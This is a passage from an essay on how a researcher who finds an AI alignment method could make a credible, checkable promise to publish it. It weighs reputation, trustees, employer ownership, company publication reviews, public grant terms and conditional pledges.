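Here V is the company's offer, K is what publishing and keeping her word are worth to her, and R is the value of the reputation she would lose. D is the penalty in any contract she has signed, and q is the chance that somebody enforces it. If K is $5 million, R is $3 million and there is no contract, she sells.

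The fear of losing a good reputation best deters people who expect to need it again. A researcher who has just sold the most valuable result of her career may never apply for another grant. Her reputation also won't suffer if nobody finds out, and the sale is hard to detect when both it and the method are secret.

A promise to the world is usually not a contract, because nobody has given the researcher anything in return for it. A funder could pay her to make the promise and write in a penalty for breaking it. If the chance of enforcement were even, the penalty would have to exceed $24 million to change her mind. Even then, a company that expected to earn much more from the method could raise its offer to cover the penalty.

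Giving the document to a third party works differently, because it lowers what the company will offer. Suppose a trustee has a full description of the method and instructions to publish it in six months, which the researcher can't cancel. The company can then buy only a six-month head start. If the head start is worth $4 million to the company, she will keep her promise even without a contract, because breaking it would cost her $8 million. A hash commitment wouldn't have this effect, because nobody can recover the method from the hash.

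She would have to trust the trustee not to leak the document or back out of publishing it. She could reduce both risks by encrypting it and splitting the key among five people, so that any three can open it. If each person has a 10% chance of leaking their part and a 10% chance of refusing to help when the date comes, and they act independently, the chance that at least three leak is about 0.9%, as is the chance that at least three refuse.

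This arrangement has two weaknesses. She can't deposit a method she hasn't found, so she can only promise in advance to deposit it before she talks to any buyer. She could also leave out an essential step, and a trustee without technical knowledge wouldn't notice.

### What an employee can promise

A more basic difficulty for an employee of a frontier developer is that she probably doesn't own the method. In Britain, employers generally own what their employees invent in the course of their normal duties. American companies usually get the same result through the employment contract. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, such a contract can't claim an invention that an employee developed entirely in her own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets. But this protection doesn't cover inventions related to the employer's business or research, so it would rarely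 help someone who had found a way to align language models.

She can't solve this by resigning, because the method stays with the company and duties of confidentiality normally outlast the job. OpenAI once also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the practice became public in 2024. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but it wouldn't have entitled him to publish its research.

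Her promise therefore depends on the company's publication review, which showed signs of getting stricter in 2025. In April the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, to protect its lead over competitors. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes new rules that included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

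All these articles rely on the same report, so they don't corroborate one another, and the scientists were describing research in general. Still, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the stricter review applies to papers that could interest competitors, and a training method that also improves instruction-following would certainly interest them. The researcher could also lose her priority during a six-month embargo. If a rival would take ten months on average, as in the slow race described earlier, the rival has about a 45% chance of publishing during the embargo.

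*WIRED* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on AI's harm to the economy, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company in September. He told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

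Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, he urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Kwon's principle is reasonable for a company whose products cause some of the effects it studies, but it could justify withholding almost any awkward result.

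An alignment breakthrough would make the company behind it look good, so reviewers would be more likely to object to losing a commercial advantage than to embarrassing findings. OpenAI's alignment research blog also suggests that the company doesn't treat all research alike.

Employees who disagree with a review can leave, as Miles Brundage did in 2024 after leading OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as saying that the company's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. Leaving helps someone who wants to write about policy in general, but not someone whose unpublished method belongs to the employer.

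### What OpenAI has said it will share

An employee could more safely promise to publish if her employer had promised first. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future. It also expected those concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

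This is close to the view that developers should publish alignment methods and keep capability methods private. But OpenAI described what it expected to happen and didn't promise to release any particular kind of result. The firmest relevant commitment in the Charter is to drive "the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community. OpenAI could argue that it had kept that commitment by licensing a method to other companies. The Charter also leaves open what to do with research that advances both safety and capabilities, which is the difficult case for our researcher.

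In *Our principles*, a newer list published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promises to "continue to do great work on technical alignment" but doesn't mention publishing it (Altman, 2026). He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment problems before going further. That would presumably involve sharing results with them, though not necessarily with anyone else.

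The last principle is adaptability, under which the company explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder points out. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. That would at least let outsiders see that the company had dropped a promise, but anyone who had relied on it would have no remedy.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by saying in advance how they would handle a breakthrough. After OpenAI published its alignment plan in 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI relayed two colleagues' challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own, with sensitive parts left vague. The colleagues argued partly that writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies. A disclosure plan would have the same advantage, and a company could write it before it had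 a method to reveal.

### Researchers with public money

Unlike an employee, a self-funded independent researcher owns her method and can publish it at any time, but nobody can require her to. A public grant could combine this freedom with some obligation to publish.

The largest recent example in alignment is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the funders. Applications are closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

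The government department behind the institute, DSIT, has a standard agreement for the grants that it funds itself. Other funders in the project may use different terms. Under DSIT's agreement:

- The recipient owns the intellectual property in whatever it produces with the grant.
- The government gets an irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide licence to use that material to support other projects, and "use" includes publishing it and licensing it to others.
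- The recipient needs written consent before it sells any asset that it acquired or improved with the money.
- For a research grant, the recipient can spend some of the money on publishing the results.

None of these terms requires the recipient to publish. But the licence gives some of the protection a trustee would, because a company can't buy exclusive control of a method that the government is already allowed to publish or pass to others. It is less clear whether the rule on asset sales covers a training method, since the agreement defines an asset broadly but gives only equipment and fixed assets as examples.

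The licence covers only material from the funding period, and the institute recommended projects of four to six months, so a breakthrough in the eighth month might fall outside it. The government also has the right to publish but no duty to do so, and could decide to keep a valuable method within the country.

The selection criteria don't require open publication either. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tells applicants to explain how they will disseminate findings, share them with key stakeholders "and/or" apply them in practice. A plan to give the method to one developer might satisfy that. The project also offers winners access to venture capital for commercial alignment products, and investors in such a product may not want competitors to have it.

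DSIT could add a duty to publish without rewriting the agreement. Each grant has a schedule of performance measures, and one of them could be to publish the main result by a set date. If a recipient doesn't make satisfactory progress towards its measures, DSIT can demand the money back. The most it could usually recover is £1 million, which would deter a sale worth £500,000 but not one worth £20 million.

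The promise would also come from an institution. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) requires lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which excludes most PhD students and anyone who works alone.

| Position | Who usually owns the method | Who can delay publication | What could enforce a promise |
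|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | She does | Nobody | Her reputation, or a trustee |
| University researcher with a DSIT grant | The university | The university | Repayment of the grant, if publication is one of its measures |
| Employee of a frontier developer | The company | The company | Only a commitment by the company itself |

### How companies have treated earlier promises

Even a company's own commitment may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Pausing puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors carry on, so this was another promise that would be far harder to keep than to make. The policy was voluntary, so Anthropic could change it without anyone else's consent. But it did so openly, and people who had relied on the commitment could see that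 it was gone.

A company can also leave a promise in its policy but fulfil it late. Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool.

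Delays of a few weeks are much less serious than a broken promise to pause. But the delayed documents were routine ones about products already on sale, and publishing them gives competitors far less than publishing a method they would want. Without a deadline, outsiders also can't tell when a late document becomes a broken promise.

### A pledge that waits for other signatures

People may break a promise because nobody else is keeping theirs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, tries to address this for employees who would like to stop work on capabilities. Each would pledge to stop for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier developer also signed. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. It was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily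 halted work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would publish the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect. People could withdraw if their circumstances changed. The proposal does not yet have a way to confirm where someone works without any risk of alerting the employer. Signatories could lose their jobs if their employer found out, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

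The requirement that all seven companies reach N signatures is demanding. If each had a 70% chance of doing so, independently of the others, all seven would succeed only about 8% of the time. Visible totals might encourage people to sign and improve those odds, but one reluctant company would still stop the pledge from taking effect.

Unlike a work stoppage, where one person who stops achieves very little, a promise to publish doesn't need a minimum number of participants. A single researcher who posts a complete method makes it available to everyone, and a minimum would only give her a reason to wait for others.

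The pledge's secret signatures and free withdrawal would also work badly for disclosure. A secret signature doesn't put the signatory's reputation at stake, so a promise to publish has to be public from the start. A researcher who can withdraw at any time will do so when she finds something worth selling. If withdrawal instead took effect after a year's notice, she would have to keep her discovery to herself for a year before selling it, and in the slow race there is about a 70% chance that a rival would publish in that time.

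A conditional pledge would suit an agreement to wait. Each team could promise not to announce a breakthrough until outsiders had tested it, provided that the other leading teams promised the same. No team would then lose its place by being careful, and fear of losing it is the main reason teams rush. A conditional pledge could also help employees ask their company for a publication policy, since managers can ignore one request more easily than 300. It wouldn't protect 300 employees who published the company's secrets, because each would still have broken a contract.

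### Terms that somebody could check

A promise such as "I will share any alignment breakthrough responsibly" is impossible to break, because the person who made it decides what counts as a breakthrough and as responsible. The table shows how our researcher could write a stricter promise, using example numbers.

| Term | Easy to evade | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | "If I solve alignment" | An outside team reproduces the main result, or she offers the method to a company, whichever comes first |
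| What she releases | "My findings" | A description and code complete enough for a competent team to repeat the main experiment |
| To whom | "The community" | Three named reviewers first, then everyone |
| By when | "As soon as possible" | To the reviewers and trustees within 14 days, and before any sale; to everyone within 180 days |
| Exceptions | "Unless it would be dangerous" | Two of the three reviewers find that publication would do serious harm, and publish a notice saying so; the exception lapses after 180 days unless they renew it |
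| Who verifies | Nobody | A reviewer confirms that the deposit is complete, and the trustees publish it on the date |

The trigger has to be an event that other people can see. It can't be that she has solved alignment, because nobody agrees on how to tell. An offer to a company is a good choice because at least one other party knows about it, and it comes just before the promise is most likely to fail.

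The exception for danger is the hardest term to write. Without one, the researcher would be promising to publish something she hasn't seen yet, however harmful it turned out to be, and people who favour withholding would be right to object. But if the exception is loose, she could call any valuable method dangerous and sell it instead of publishing it. The reviewers should therefore have no financial interest in any likely buyer, and the promise should state that a buyer's offer is never a reason to delay publication. A deadline, like those used in software security, would require the reviewers to justify any further secrecy.

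Even these terms don't catch someone who finds a method and tells only the buyer, because other people can't distinguish a researcher who has broken her promise from one who has found nothing. A researcher could reduce this problem by declaring publicly every six months that she hasn't offered an alignment method to any company. Some internet companies similarly state at regular intervals that they have received no secret government orders, and stop if they receive one. She could still lie, but it is easier to prove that a written statement is false than that she abandoned an intention to publish, and the buyer would know she had lied.

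A company can profit from a method without selling it, so its promise would need a different trigger. It could promise to publish any alignment method within six months of first using it in a released model. Outsiders can see when a model comes out but not how it was trained, so an auditor with access to the training records would have to confirm which methods the company had used. If a company won't sign such a promise, its employees can honestly promise only to ask for permission to publish.
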